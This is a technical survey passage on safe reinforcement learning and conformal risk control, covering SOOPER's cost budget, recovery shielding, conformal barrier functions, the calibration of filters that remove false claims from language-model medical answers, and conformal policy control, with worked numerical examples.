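SOOPER's test can allow an expected cost above the budget, as the corridor with 20 shortcuts shows. Suppose a crash costs 1, a detour costs nothing, and the budget is 0.10. Until it crashes, the robot has incurred no cost, and the forecast for the next shortcut is 0.05, the 5% chance of a crash, so every shortcut passes the test. Without discounting, a robot that takes them all has an expected cost of 0.64, more than six times the budget, even with a perfect model. This happens because SOOPER counts the costs the robot has incurred but not the risks it has survived. The budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids the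 problem by deducting each risk from the budget in advance. In a noisy environment, SOOPER's rule ensures only that whenever the new policy acts, switching to the known policy immediately afterwards would keep the expected total cost below d, given what has happened so far.

The penalty weight λ in the theorem is also very large. It is proportional to γ/(1 − γ) and inversely proportional to the noise. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, costs of at most 1, noise of 0.1 and a calibration multiple of 2, λ is 5,940, so an uncertainty of only 0.001 would add almost 6 to the forecast at every step. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues tuned λ. Raising it made the robot keep to the budget more reliably but earn less reward.

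### Regret while learning

The second theorem limits regret, the total reward the agent loses because it does not yet know the best policy. If π* is the best policy within the budget and π_n is what the robot runs in episode n, including any switch to the safe policy, then

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_n)\big) \le O\big(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\big).$$

J_r is the expected discounted reward, and Γ is the most information that the data from N episodes could give about f. If Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N, the average loss per episode shrinks to zero. This holds for very smooth kernels, where Γ grows roughly like a power of log N. Some earlier theorems covered only the final policy and did not limit the reward lost before reaching it.

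The proof splits the loss in each episode into two parts. The first is the reward that even π* would lose if it ran under the switch, because the pessimistic forecast sometimes stops actions that are in fact safe. π* has some margin below the budget, so the switch can fire needlessly only when the accumulated uncertainty exceeds that margin. The second part comes from planning in an imperfect model. The gap between simulated and real reward is at most a multiple of the uncertainty along the robot's path. The exploration bonus is large enough to cover both parts. An episode with a large loss must therefore pass through uncertain states, where it yields a lot of information, and Γ limits how often that can happen.

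The constants make the bound useless for predicting how many episodes a real robot needs. One caps the likelihood ratio between π* and the safe policy. It is at least 3.5 million for a car whose steering and throttle each range from −1 to 1 and whose safe policy varies its actions with a standard deviation of 0.5. The bound also grows as the margin of π* shrinks.

If the safe policy has a higher safety cost than π* from some states, the agent may never reach π*. It then converges to the best policy that always lets the safe policy take over without exceeding the safety budget.

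### Experiments in simulation and on a race car

For the experiments, Wendl and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and used their disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. This works for complex robots and camera images, but nothing guarantees that the disagreement covers the true error.

The SOOPER experiments began by training safe policies in simulators whose physics differed from the test environment, for example in the length of a pole or the strength of a motor. To make these policies cautious, the training raised the cost wherever the simulators predicted different next states. SOOPER then continued learning in the test environment on five tasks, with five random seeds each. The comparison included SAILR, an earlier algorithm that also falls back on a backup policy, and two standard constrained-learning methods that don't guarantee safety during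 training. All the algorithms started from the same safe policy.

SOOPER kept the average cost within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. No other algorithm that did so earned clearly more reward. Each cost figure is an average over 128 episodes, so the test measures expected cost, which is also the quantity the theorem is about.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires, with 60 control decisions per second. The cost of hitting a tire increased with the car's kinetic energy. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, the car learned to earn about twice that policy's reward. Across five repetitions, its average cost stayed within the budget throughout. In a second test, the researchers trained the safe policy on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved without exceeding the budget.

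Other tests examined parts of the method:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulated episodes no longer end where the switch would fire | Costs stayed high on the two tasks tested |
| Emergency braking replaces the learned safe policy | Within the budget, but slower learning |
| The new policy starts from scratch | No success within 200 episodes |
| Random disturbances of up to 0.25 on controls ranging from −1 to 1 | Still within the budget |

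The braking and from-scratch tests show that a good safe policy speeds up learning and limits safety violations. A robot that brakes is safe but learns nothing about how to reach the goal.

### Recovery to an invariant set

SOOPER's budget permits some harm, whereas the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) limits the probability that the robot ever enters an unsafe state. It needs a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region of safe states that the robot never leaves while that controller is running.

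At each step, the shield checks a plan made up of one action from the new policy followed by N steps of the backup controller. A Gaussian process model predicts an ellipsoid of likely states for each step of the plan. If all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last lies in the invariant set, the shield allows the new policy's action. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

The robot starts inside the invariant set. If each test is wrong with probability at most ε_t, the chance of a violation in the whole run is at most the sum of the ε_t. With ε_t = 0.01% and 1,000 steps, the run is safe with probability at least 90%. This sum counts every risk in advance, so it does not have SOOPER's problem in the corridor. Computing the ellipsoids by formula also takes much less computation than simulation, which would need about 46,000 simulated futures per decision to check a tolerance of 0.01%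 with 99% confidence.

The guarantee requires a calibrated model and predictions that are very nearly Gaussian. In Goodall's checks, the predictions for all four obstacle tasks failed a test for skewness at every step from the twelfth onward. The deviations were small, but a tolerance of 0.01% depends on the extreme tail of the distribution. The ellipsoids are also too small, because their width comes from the one-dimensional normal distribution. At that width, a four-dimensional ellipsoid contains 99.2% of the probability instead of the stated 99.99%.

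The shielded agents had no violations at the end of training on any of ten simulated tasks, although some occurred early on, before the model was calibrated. Shielding sometimes lowered returns. On a task that required balancing a pole while moving at a set speed, the shielded agent's average return was 30.7. An agent trained with a Lagrangian penalty reached 171.0 but was safe only 81.1% of the time. On a hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright and collected the full reward for doing so, but the new policy never controlled it. The linear backup controller could guarantee safety only in a region too small for hopping.

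### Conformal barrier functions and a circular error bound

A control barrier function replaces the forecast over many steps with a condition at each instant. It is a function h(x) of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. A safety filter changes the robot's control u as little as possible to satisfy

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot \hat f(x,u) \ \ge\ -a\,h(x) + r\,\|\nabla h(x)\|,$$

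where f̂ is the model's prediction of how the state will change and a is a positive constant. The left side is the predicted rate of change of h. The robot may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. The margin r allows for model error. If the true rate of change of the state never differs from the prediction by more than r, the robot stays in the safe region.

An engineer can choose r by conformal calibration, which means running the current policy many times, recording the largest model error in each run and taking a high quantile of these errors. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, explain why this is circular. Adding a filter with margin r creates a new policy, which takes the robot to other states and applies other controls. The model may be less accurate there, so the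 old bound may not hold. Measuring the errors again gives a different r, and therefore another policy.

In their counterexample, a robot on a line has to stay at x ≥ 0 and starts somewhere between 0 and 1. In the model, a control u moves the robot right at speed u, but in reality it moves the robot left at speed (1 + x)u. The calibration policy always applies u = −0.3, so the robot moves right and every run is safe. The model error stays below 1.34 in 90% of these runs. A filter with r = 1.34 then applies a control of at least 0.84 to push the robot away from the boundary. This moves the robot left instead, with a model error of more than 2.5, and the robot leaves the safe region in every run.

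The remedy is to limit how much the error can grow when the policy changes. Suppose that changing the margin from r_j to r changes the largest error of a run by at most κ|r − r_j|, whatever the starting state. If q_j is the quantile under the current policy, the next margin has to satisfy

$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|.$$

With κ = 0.3, a current margin of 2.0 and a measured quantile of 1.35, the smallest valid margin is 1.5. Reducing the margin by 0.5 changes the policy, which can add at most 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the error, and 1.35 + 0.15 = 1.5. After each update, the engineer runs the new policy, measures the errors again and repeats the calculation.

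The next policy keeps the robot safe for a whole run with probability at least 1 − α, and this guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration runs. This high-probability guarantee requires a strict quantile. With 200 runs, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the method uses the 198th smallest error, and it needs at least 150 runs to work. The guarantee covers one update at a time and does not cover the first policy, which may be unsafe. It also assumes that the starting state is the only source of randomness.

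Finding κ is the hard part. A provable value follows from the Lipschitz constants of the robot, the model and the filter, but it grows exponentially with the length of a run. The simple formula for the next margin requires κ below 1, and the proof that the margins settle requires κ below 1/3. Online conformal updates, like those Huang and colleagues used for highway driving, don't require κ, but they bound only an average over time.

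Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, using κ = 0.3. The margin fell from 2.75 to about 2.38 within roughly two updates. The target was for the model error to stay within the margin in at least 90% of runs:

| Method | Runs with the error within the margin | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate, with no allowance for the policy change | 87.2% | 100% |
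| Recalibrate, with the allowance | 99.8% | 100% |

Only the full method met the target, but no robot hit an obstacle under any of the three methods. An error above the margin need not cause a collision, because it may occur far from an obstacle or push the robot away from one. The maze therefore supports the claim about model error, but the evidence that ignoring the policy change can be dangerous comes from the robot on the line.

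## Filtering false claims from medical answers

Recalibrating a robot's safety filter is circular because the filter changes where the robot goes. A filter that deletes doubtful claims from a language model's answers avoids this problem because it doesn't affect what the model writes. Old and new answers are therefore exchangeable as long as people keep asking the same kinds of questions.

Software first splits the answer into separate claims, such as "ibuprofen can irritate the stomach". Each claim gets a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the filter deletes every claim whose score is below a threshold λ. The scores may be poor, since a language model often produces them by rating its own claims. Calibration must find a λ that limits the errors even when the scores are poor.

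### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended split conformal prediction from yes-or-no errors to any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Write L_i(λ) for the loss on calibration case i at threshold λ, and B for the largest possible loss. The method picks the loosest threshold that passes a simple test:

$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

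The extra B is the largest possible loss, and it stands in for the loss on the new case, which is not yet known. The expected loss on the new case is then at most α.

In the proof, a hypothetical analyst who already knows the new case's loss picks the loosest threshold λ* at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. This λ* does not depend on which of the n + 1 cases is the new one. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ* equals that average, which is at most α. The real method uses B in place of the unknown loss, which can only make the threshold stricter. A stricter threshold never raises the loss, so the bound also holds at the method's threshold.

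Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto used a filter of this kind in 2024 and set the loss to 1 if the filtered answer contains any false claim and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are 99 calibration answers and α is 10%. If k answers still contain a false claim at some threshold, the test requires (k + 1)/100 ≤ 0.1, so k can be at most nine. When the scores vary continuously, the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1). With B = 1 and n = 99, this lower bound is 8%, which is close to the 10% tolerance.

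As in split conformal prediction, the number of calibration answers, n, must be at least 1/α − 1, where α is the tolerance. With fewer, the method deletes everything. A tolerance of 1% needs 99 calibration answers. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 needs 9,999, all of them free of false claims after filtering. Someone has to check every claim in those answers.

Reaching 95% confidence in a 1% limit took 299 clean trials for the reactor, but conformal risk control needs only 99 because its guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a program that outlines polyps in medical images so that it would miss at most 10% of a polyp's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits must have exceeded 10%.

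### A stricter filter can do worse

Counting any answer with a false claim as a failure is too strict for long answers. If one of twenty claims is false, deleting the whole answer also removes nineteen correct ones. Prinster and colleagues instead limit the false discovery rate, the share of kept claims that are false, which they count as 0 when the filter keeps nothing.

This loss can rise as the filter tightens. Suppose an answer has five claims. The claims with scores 0.95 and 0.40 are false, and those with scores 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 are true.

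| Threshold | Claims kept | False claims kept | Share false | Highest share at this or any stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 | 2 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.92 removes three true claims and leaves the false claim that the model was most confident in. The last step of the proof then fails, because the method's threshold is stricter than λ* but may have a higher loss.

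The last column shows a fix proposed by Angelopoulos and colleagues, which replaces the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. The new loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter, so the guarantee holds again, but it can greatly overstate the actual loss. For example, an answer whose most confident claim is false counts as entirely false until the threshold is strict enough to remove that claim.

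Without a repair, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever α is. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that the damage depends on how many thresholds the method can choose from. In their example, every threshold except the strictest has the same true violation rate p > α, and the results at different thresholds are independent. If q is the chance that one such threshold passes the test by luck and there are m of them, the expected loss is

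$$p\,\big(1-(1-q)^m\big).$$

With p = 20%, 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, q is only 0.27%, but the expected loss rises from 4.7% with 100 unsafe thresholds to 18.6% with 1,000. An operator who tests many policies and deploys the least conservative one that looks safe has the same problem.

### Searching from the safe side

Prinster and colleagues reversed the search. Their generalized conformal risk control starts at the strictest threshold, loosens it step by step, and stops just before the first threshold that fails the test. A loose threshold that passes by luck no longer matters if a stricter one has already failed. In the example with 1,000 unsafe thresholds, the search has only a 0.27% chance of going past the safe threshold, and the expected loss is about 0.05%.

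The new search is still not safe for every loss, as Prinster and colleagues showed with three cases and a tolerance of 2/3:

| Case | Loosest threshold | Second | Third | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two of the cases are used for calibration and the other is new. A threshold passes if the two calibration losses add up to at most 1. When A and B are the calibration cases, the search accepts the third threshold, where both losses are 0, and stops before the second, where they add up to 1.5. The new case, C, has a loss of 1 at the third threshold. The loss is also 1 when A or B is the new case, so the expected loss is 1 instead of 2/3.

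The example works because swapping one calibration case moves the threshold to exactly the wrong place. The theorem limits how much such a swap can matter:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] \le \alpha + K\varepsilon.$$

K is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the most that the loss on any case can change per unit of threshold. ε is the average distance the chosen threshold moves when another case replaces one of the calibration cases. If K is 3 and a swap moves the threshold by 0.001 on average, the bound is 0.3 percentage points above α. The theorem also assumes that the strictest threshold keeps every case's loss within α. A filter that deletes everything at its strictest threshold meets this condition.

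An operator who knows K can remove the excess by running the search at a slightly lower tolerance. To find how much lower, the operator uses the calibration data to check how far the threshold would move if one more case had the smallest or the largest possible loss.

### The test on medical questions

Prinster and colleagues tested their method on MedLFQA, which combines about 4,850 medical questions from four sets. Most are consumer health questions, and 627 concern medications. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model several generations old, had written the answers, and GPT-4o had split them into claims. The confidence scores were the language model's ratings of its own claims. The researchers randomly split the questions 25 times, each time using 70% for calibration and 30% for testing. They tried 20 tolerances between 0.5% and 10%, with 200 candidate thresholds.

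They compared their own search with ordinary conformal risk control, using the repaired losses from the last column of the five-claim table, and with Learn Then Test. Learn Then Test accepts a threshold only if the data give strong evidence that its expected loss is at most α, and it corrects for the number of thresholds tested. This guarantee fails with probability at most δ, even for losses that rise and fall as the threshold changes, but it requires a stricter filter. With 99 cases, losses of 0 or 1 and both α and δ at 10%, even an exact test of one threshold would allow at most five violations, compared with nine under conformal risk control.

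The new search kept the average false discovery rate at or below the target at every tolerance. It also kept at least as many of the true claims as the other two methods, and often many more. The repaired losses did worse because they take each answer's worst case separately. Different answers reach their worst at different thresholds, so averaging their worst cases gives a much higher value than the worst average at any single threshold. The comparison with Learn Then Test is less fair because that method provides a stronger guarantee, which limits how many claims it can keep.

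In this experiment, a claim counted as false if GPT-3.5 Turbo judged that a reference answer did not support it. A language model had written hundreds of the reference answers. The guarantee therefore limits the share of claims that this judge rejects. If the judge caught only two thirds of the false claims and never rejected a true one, a measured rate of 5% would mean a real rate of 7.5%. A clinic that switched to a newer model would have to recalibrate, because the new model's answers are not exchangeable with the old ones.

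The average can also hide differences between topics. If 20% of the kept claims were false in answers about medications and 2.5% in all others, the overall rate would be about 4.8%, within a limit of 5%. John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, who produced the annotated answers, designed their own filter so that its guarantee holds across different groups of questions, but that guarantee is for a stricter loss, which counts any false claim as a failure.

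### Does the theorem cover this loss?

The theorem requires the loss to change gradually with the threshold, but the false discovery rate can jump. In the five-claim answer, it rises from 50% to 100% when the threshold passes 0.90. No finite K allows such a jump, so the theorem does not apply to a threshold that can take any value.

The theorem does apply if the method can choose only from a fixed list. If the 200 thresholds are numbered from 1 to 200, a loss between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1 from one threshold to the next, so K is at most 1, and ε is the average number of places the choice moves after a swap. If one swap in ten moves it by one place, the bound is 10 percentage points above α, which is useless for a tolerance of 5%. To keep the excess under half a point, fewer than one swap in 200 may move the choice at all. That is possible with about 3,400 calibration answers,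 since a swap changes the average loss very little, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The evidence that the filter met its limit is therefore mainly experimental. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of smoothness depends on the unknown environment, and their conformal policy control avoids the condition by calibrating the policy instead of a filter.

Aldirawi and colleagues require no smoothness. They assume that the cases are independent draws from one source, that the list of m thresholds is fixed in advance, and that the strictest threshold has an expected loss of at most α. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss at the chosen threshold is then at most α + D, where

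$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}}.$$

Their proof bounds the estimation error at all m thresholds at once, so the same argument covers a search from the safe side. With 200 thresholds and 3,400 calibration answers, D is about 3.2 percentage points. To guarantee a false discovery rate of 5%, the medical filter would have to run at a tolerance of 1.8%, and it couldn't guarantee any rate below 3.2%. D grows slowly with the number of thresholds. With 10,000 cases, going from 100 thresholds to 200 raises it only from 1.78 to 1.92 points. The √(ln m / n) rate can't be improved in general for the ordinary search, because Aldirawi and colleagues constructed cases in which its excess over the tolerance is of that order.

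One test of the correction used a program that detects objects in photographs, with a loss that penalized both missed objects and long lists of detections. The tolerance was 33%, and the calibration set had 2,500 photographs. The measured loss exceeded 33% in about 48% of random splits with ordinary conformal risk control and in about 1% with the correction. With repaired losses, it did so in 2% of splits, but the program kept 12.6 detections per photograph, compared with 8.7 with the correction. The formal guarantee for the corrected method requires the last threshold on the list to have an expected loss of at most α − D, about 29% here, but its measured loss was about 32%.

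In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) measures stability by its effect on the loss. His theorem compares the average losses of two methods over the same n + 1 cases. The first method leaves out each case in turn, sets a threshold from the other n, and records the loss on the omitted case. The reference method sets a single threshold from all n + 1 cases. If the expected gap between the two averages is at most s, and the reference method keeps the expected loss at or below α − s, then the first method keeps it at or below α.

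The theorem does not require smoothness, but applying it requires a value for s. For gradual losses, if the average loss crosses α with a slope of at least g and stays clear of α at all looser thresholds, the excess is at most K/(g(n + 1)). With K = 2, g = 0.5 and n = 999 cases, this bound is 0.4 percentage points. For other losses, Angelopoulos estimates s by drawing many artificial data sets from the calibration data and repeating the comparison on each. Nobody has proved that this estimate is reliable here.

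| Result | Main assumptions | Bound on the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prinster and colleagues | Exchangeable cases, gradual loss | α + Kε |
| Angelopoulos, gradual losses | Exchangeable cases, gradual loss, one clear crossing of α | α + K/(g(n + 1)) |
| Aldirawi and colleagues | Independent cases, fixed list of thresholds | α + D |

Of these, Aldirawi and colleagues give the only bound a user can compute before seeing any data, and it is also the most conservative when the loss is well behaved. Angelopoulos's search is the least conservative because it selects the loosest threshold that passes, even if a stricter one has failed.

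When Angelopoulos tested the false discovery rate on the polyp images, the estimated s was only 0.007 percentage points with 500 calibration images, and the corrected and uncorrected thresholds were almost the same. That result may not carry over to medical answers, because dropping one claim from a short answer can double the share of false claims, while dropping one of an image's many pixels barely changes the share of false pixels. Angelopoulos suggests smoothing irregular losses with random noise. If the filter drew its threshold at random from a window 0.02 wide, the expected loss would have a K of at most 50, so the threshold would still have to be very stable for the bound to be useful.

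### Choosing among whole answers

Deleting claims can also leave an answer that is true but useless. A mathematical argument is no longer a proof if a step is missing, and a filter can't supply that step. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) instead calibrate the distribution the answer is drawn from. Their method draws several complete answers, scores each one and picks at random among those above a threshold. An answer's score is the product of its claims' confidence scores, so ten claims at 0.95 each give 0.60.

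The method always keeps the option of declining to answer, with a fixed weight of 10%. The sampled answers split the other 90% equally, so with 20 answers, each has a weight of 4.5%. If four pass the threshold, the weight left is 10% + 18% = 28%, and the method declines with probability 10/28, or about 36%. If no answer passes, it always declines.

The loss is 1 if the chosen answer contains a false claim, and declining counts as 0. If one of the four passing answers contains a false claim, the expected loss for that question is 4.5/28, or 16%. If a slightly stricter threshold removes one of the correct answers, the expected loss rises to 4.5/23.5, or 19%. This loss is therefore not monotonic either, so Emmenegger and colleagues replace the loss at each threshold with its highest value at that threshold or any stricter one. This change had little downside in their tests, because averaging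 over 20 answers already makes the loss nearly monotonic.

When the final answer comes from a batch drawn in this way, the limit α holds exactly. For a sampler that draws directly from the model's full distribution above the threshold, it holds only asymptotically, as the calibration batches become very large.

Emmenegger and colleagues tested the method on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, but not on medical questions. They used answers from Llama 3.3 70B and compared the method with Mohri and Hashimoto's filter. Both methods met their limits on the biographies. On the mathematics problems, the filter left very many solutions incomplete once the target required at least 60% of outputs to be free of false claims. As the target rose, a larger share of the solutions that the new method did give were complete.

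The biographies were a less clear success. When the new method gave a biography, a language model that rated the results preferred it to the filter's. Overall, though, the rater preferred the filter, because it rated a heavily edited biography above a refusal. Biographies from the new method were slightly less likely to be entirely true than those from the filter. The limit allows this because refusals count as safe. For example, a method that refuses half the questions and includes a false claim in 20% of its answers has an expected loss of 10%.

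## Conformal policy control: how far a new policy may depart from a safe one

A filter on finished answers can only remove material, but an agent that explores must take actions its old policy rarely took. The old data therefore come from a different policy than the one that will act. Prinster and colleagues presented a method for this case, conformal policy control, at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. It starts with a safe reference policy and an optimized policy, and uses records of the safe policy to calculate how far the agent may move toward the optimized one. It needs no model of the environment and no knowledge of how engineers trained the optimized policy.

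A small example is enough to show every step. The agent has three actions, and only the third breaks the constraint:

| Action | Safe policy | Optimized policy | Likelihood ratio | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.22 | No |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.30 | 3.75 | No |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.50 | 25 | Yes |

The operator doesn't know in advance which actions are harmful, but has records of 200 actions by the safe policy and their losses. Suppose the action counts match the expected proportions exactly, at 180, 16 and 4. The risk tolerance α is 15%.

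### Why the boldest policy that looks safe is often unsafe

The operator can weight each record by its likelihood ratio, as in the reactor example. This is called importance weighting. The optimized policy takes the third action 25 times as often as the safe policy does, so each of the four violations counts 25 times. The weighted total is 100 violations in 200 actions, or 50%, which is the optimized policy's true rate.

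The optimized policy is far over the limit, but the safe policy's rate is only 2%, so a policy between the two could stay within it. An operator might order candidate policies from most to least cautious, estimate the risk of each from the same 200 records, and deploy the least cautious one whose estimated risk is at most 15%.

Like the choice among twenty equally risky policies, this rule favours candidates that were lucky in the data, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. In a sample with two violations instead of four, every candidate looks half as risky as it is, and the operator picks a much bolder one. A sample with six violations makes the operator too cautious, but this doesn't offset the harm from the lucky samples. Prinster and colleagues add that the effect compounds when an agent learns in rounds. Each bold choice moves the agent toward actions with less data, where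 larger errors make the next selection favour lucky candidates even more.

### Clipping the likelihood ratio

Conformal policy control builds its candidates by capping the optimized policy. No action may keep a probability of more than β times its probability under the safe policy:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) = \frac{\min\{\pi_{\text{opt}}(a \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid x)\}}{\psi(\beta)}.$$

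The normalizer ψ(β) is the sum of the capped probabilities, and dividing by it makes the constrained policy add up to 1. With β = 3, the caps for the three actions are 2.70, 0.24 and 0.06. The first action keeps its probability of 0.20, the second drops from 0.30 to 0.24, and the third drops from 0.50 to 0.06. These add up to 0.50, so the constrained policy is (0.40, 0.48, 0.12).

The constrained policy takes the second action more often than either the safe policy or the optimized policy does, because much of the probability that the third action loses goes to the second. The constrained policy equals the safe policy when β is 0.22 or below, where the cap applies to every action, and equals the optimized policy when β is 25 or above, where the cap applies to none.

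If the safe policy never takes some action, the cap is zero for every β, and the agent will never try that action. The method only lets an agent do more often what the safe policy did occasionally. If the safe policy always responds to a situation in the same way, the agent must respond that way too. The theory requires that the policies give positive probability to the same actions.

Prinster and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Damani and others with using a likelihood ratio as a safety filter, though the user had to choose the threshold. Most other methods that keep a new policy near an old one have the same drawback. They penalize distance or limit the size of each update, and the user has to try several settings and run each resulting policy to see how dangerous it is. Conformal policy control instead uses the data to determine β after the user states α.

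### Choosing β from past losses

For each candidate β, the method gives the i-th past action a weight w_i, its probability under the constrained policy divided by its probability under the safe one. It then computes an adjusted risk:

$$\hat R(\beta) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}}.$$

The terms with w_max stand for the next action, which the agent has not yet drawn. The method assumes that this action will have the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss, B. Conformal risk control includes an extra B for the same reason, but does not weight it.

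With β = 3, the weights of the three actions are 0.44, 6 and 6. The 200 records have a total weight of 80 + 96 + 24 = 200, and violations account for 24 of that. Adding the worst case, a violation with weight 6, gives (24 + 6)/(200 + 6), or 14.6%.

| β | Constrained policy | Weight of a violation | Adjusted risk | True violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67, 0.27, 0.07 | 3.3 | 8.2% | 6.7% |
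| 2 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 5.0 | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.48, 0.12 | 6.0 | 14.6% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.17 | 8.3 | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 0.29, 0.43, 0.29 | 14.3 | 33.3% | 28.6% |
| 25 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 25.0 | 55.6% | 50.0% |

The search starts at the safe end, raises β and stops just before the first value that fails. At β = 5 the adjusted risk is above 15%, so the method deploys the policy for β = 3. On a finer grid, the search would reach β = 3.24.

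The direction of the search matters because the risk need not rise steadily with β. If the second action were the harmful one, the true violation rates for the same six values would be 27%, 40%, 48%, 50%, 43% and 30%. Starting from the safe end, as for the medical filter, may then miss a good policy. With a tolerance of 35%, the search would stop at β = 1 and never reach the optimized policy, even though that policy's true rate is within the limit.

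The naive rule deploys the boldest of these six candidates with an unadjusted estimate of at most 15%, or the safe policy if none qualifies. Over all possible samples of 200 safe actions, its average true violation rate is about 18%, compared with about 12% for the conformal rule. In a sample with two violations and the usual number of second actions (16), the naive rule picks β = 10 and the conformal rule picks β = 5.

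The worst-case term also limits the agent when the records contain no violations at all. The weights of n past actions add up to about n, so the adjusted risk is then about w_max/(n + w_max), and it stays within α only if

$$w_{\max} \lesssim \frac{\alpha n}{1-\alpha}.$$

With 200 records and a tolerance of α = 15%, the new policy can make an action at most about 35 times as likely as it is under the safe policy. With α = 1%, the limit is about 2 times. An agent with a strict tolerance therefore has to stay close to the safe policy until it has a lot of data, even if it has recorded no violations.

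### Drawing actions from the constrained policy

For a language model, ψ(β) is a sum over every possible text, which no computer can evaluate. Accept-reject sampling avoids it. The software draws an action from the optimized policy and accepts it with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{opt}}(a \mid x)}\right\}.$$

If the agent rejects the action, it draws again. With β = 3, it always accepts the first action, accepts the second 80% of the time and accepts the third 12% of the time. The accepted actions then have the intended proportions of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.06. The agent never carries out a rejected action, so rejections only add computing time.

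In this example, the software accepts half the draws. It could also draw from the safe policy, with a different acceptance rule, but it would accept only one draw in six. In general, the acceptance rate is ψ(β) for draws from the optimized policy and ψ(β)/β for draws from the safe one, so the safe policy is the better source only when β is below 1. If both rates are low, Prinster and colleagues suggest drawing from a mixture of the two policies or using a Markov chain that compares each draw only with the previous one.

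Calibration still requires a value for ψ(β), which the software estimates by averaging the acceptance probability over samples from the optimized policy. None of this involves training, so the same pair of policies can serve users with different risk tolerances.

### The theorem

Suppose the safe policy's true risk is at most α, and losses lie between 0 and B. The theorem then bounds the expected loss of the next action:

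$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \text{where}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\hat\beta' - \hat\beta''|}{\min(\hat\beta',\hat\beta'')}\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

Here β̂′ and β̂″ are the values the method would choose from two calibration sets that differ in one action. The stability term ε is therefore a limit on the average relative change in β when one action replaces another. If α is 15%, B is 1 and such a swap changes β by 2% on average, the bound is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.02, or 16.7%.

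The proof begins, like the one for conformal risk control, with a hypothetical analyst's bound β*. For every fixed β up to β*, the weighted average loss is at most α. The method never chooses a β above β*, but its choice isn't fixed because it depends on which action came last, and ε accounts for this dependence. The factor max(α, B − α) is the largest possible distance between a single loss and α. Angelopoulos splits the classic proof in a similar way, showing that a monotonic loss makes the threshold perfectly stable and that this stability gives the bound.

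In the three-action example, only four of the 200 records are violations, and on a fine grid, replacing one of them with a harmless first action raises β from 3.24 to 4.42. Averaged over the actions the agent might take next, ε is about 9%, and the theorem guarantees only 22.6% for a tolerance of 15%. With 2,000 records in the same proportions, ε falls to about 0.6% and the bound to 15.5%. The bound can be far above the actual rate, which averaged about 12% with 200 records on the coarse grid. But an operator with few recorded violations shouldn't treat α as the guaranteed rate.

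The bound of Aldirawi and colleagues has no stability term, but it doesn't cover a change of policy.

### Smoothness by construction

The medical filter's loss could jump when the threshold moved slightly, and the operator had no control over that. In conformal policy control, β changes only how often the agent takes a given action, not the loss from that action. The way this frequency is calculated prevents it from jumping when β changes slightly.

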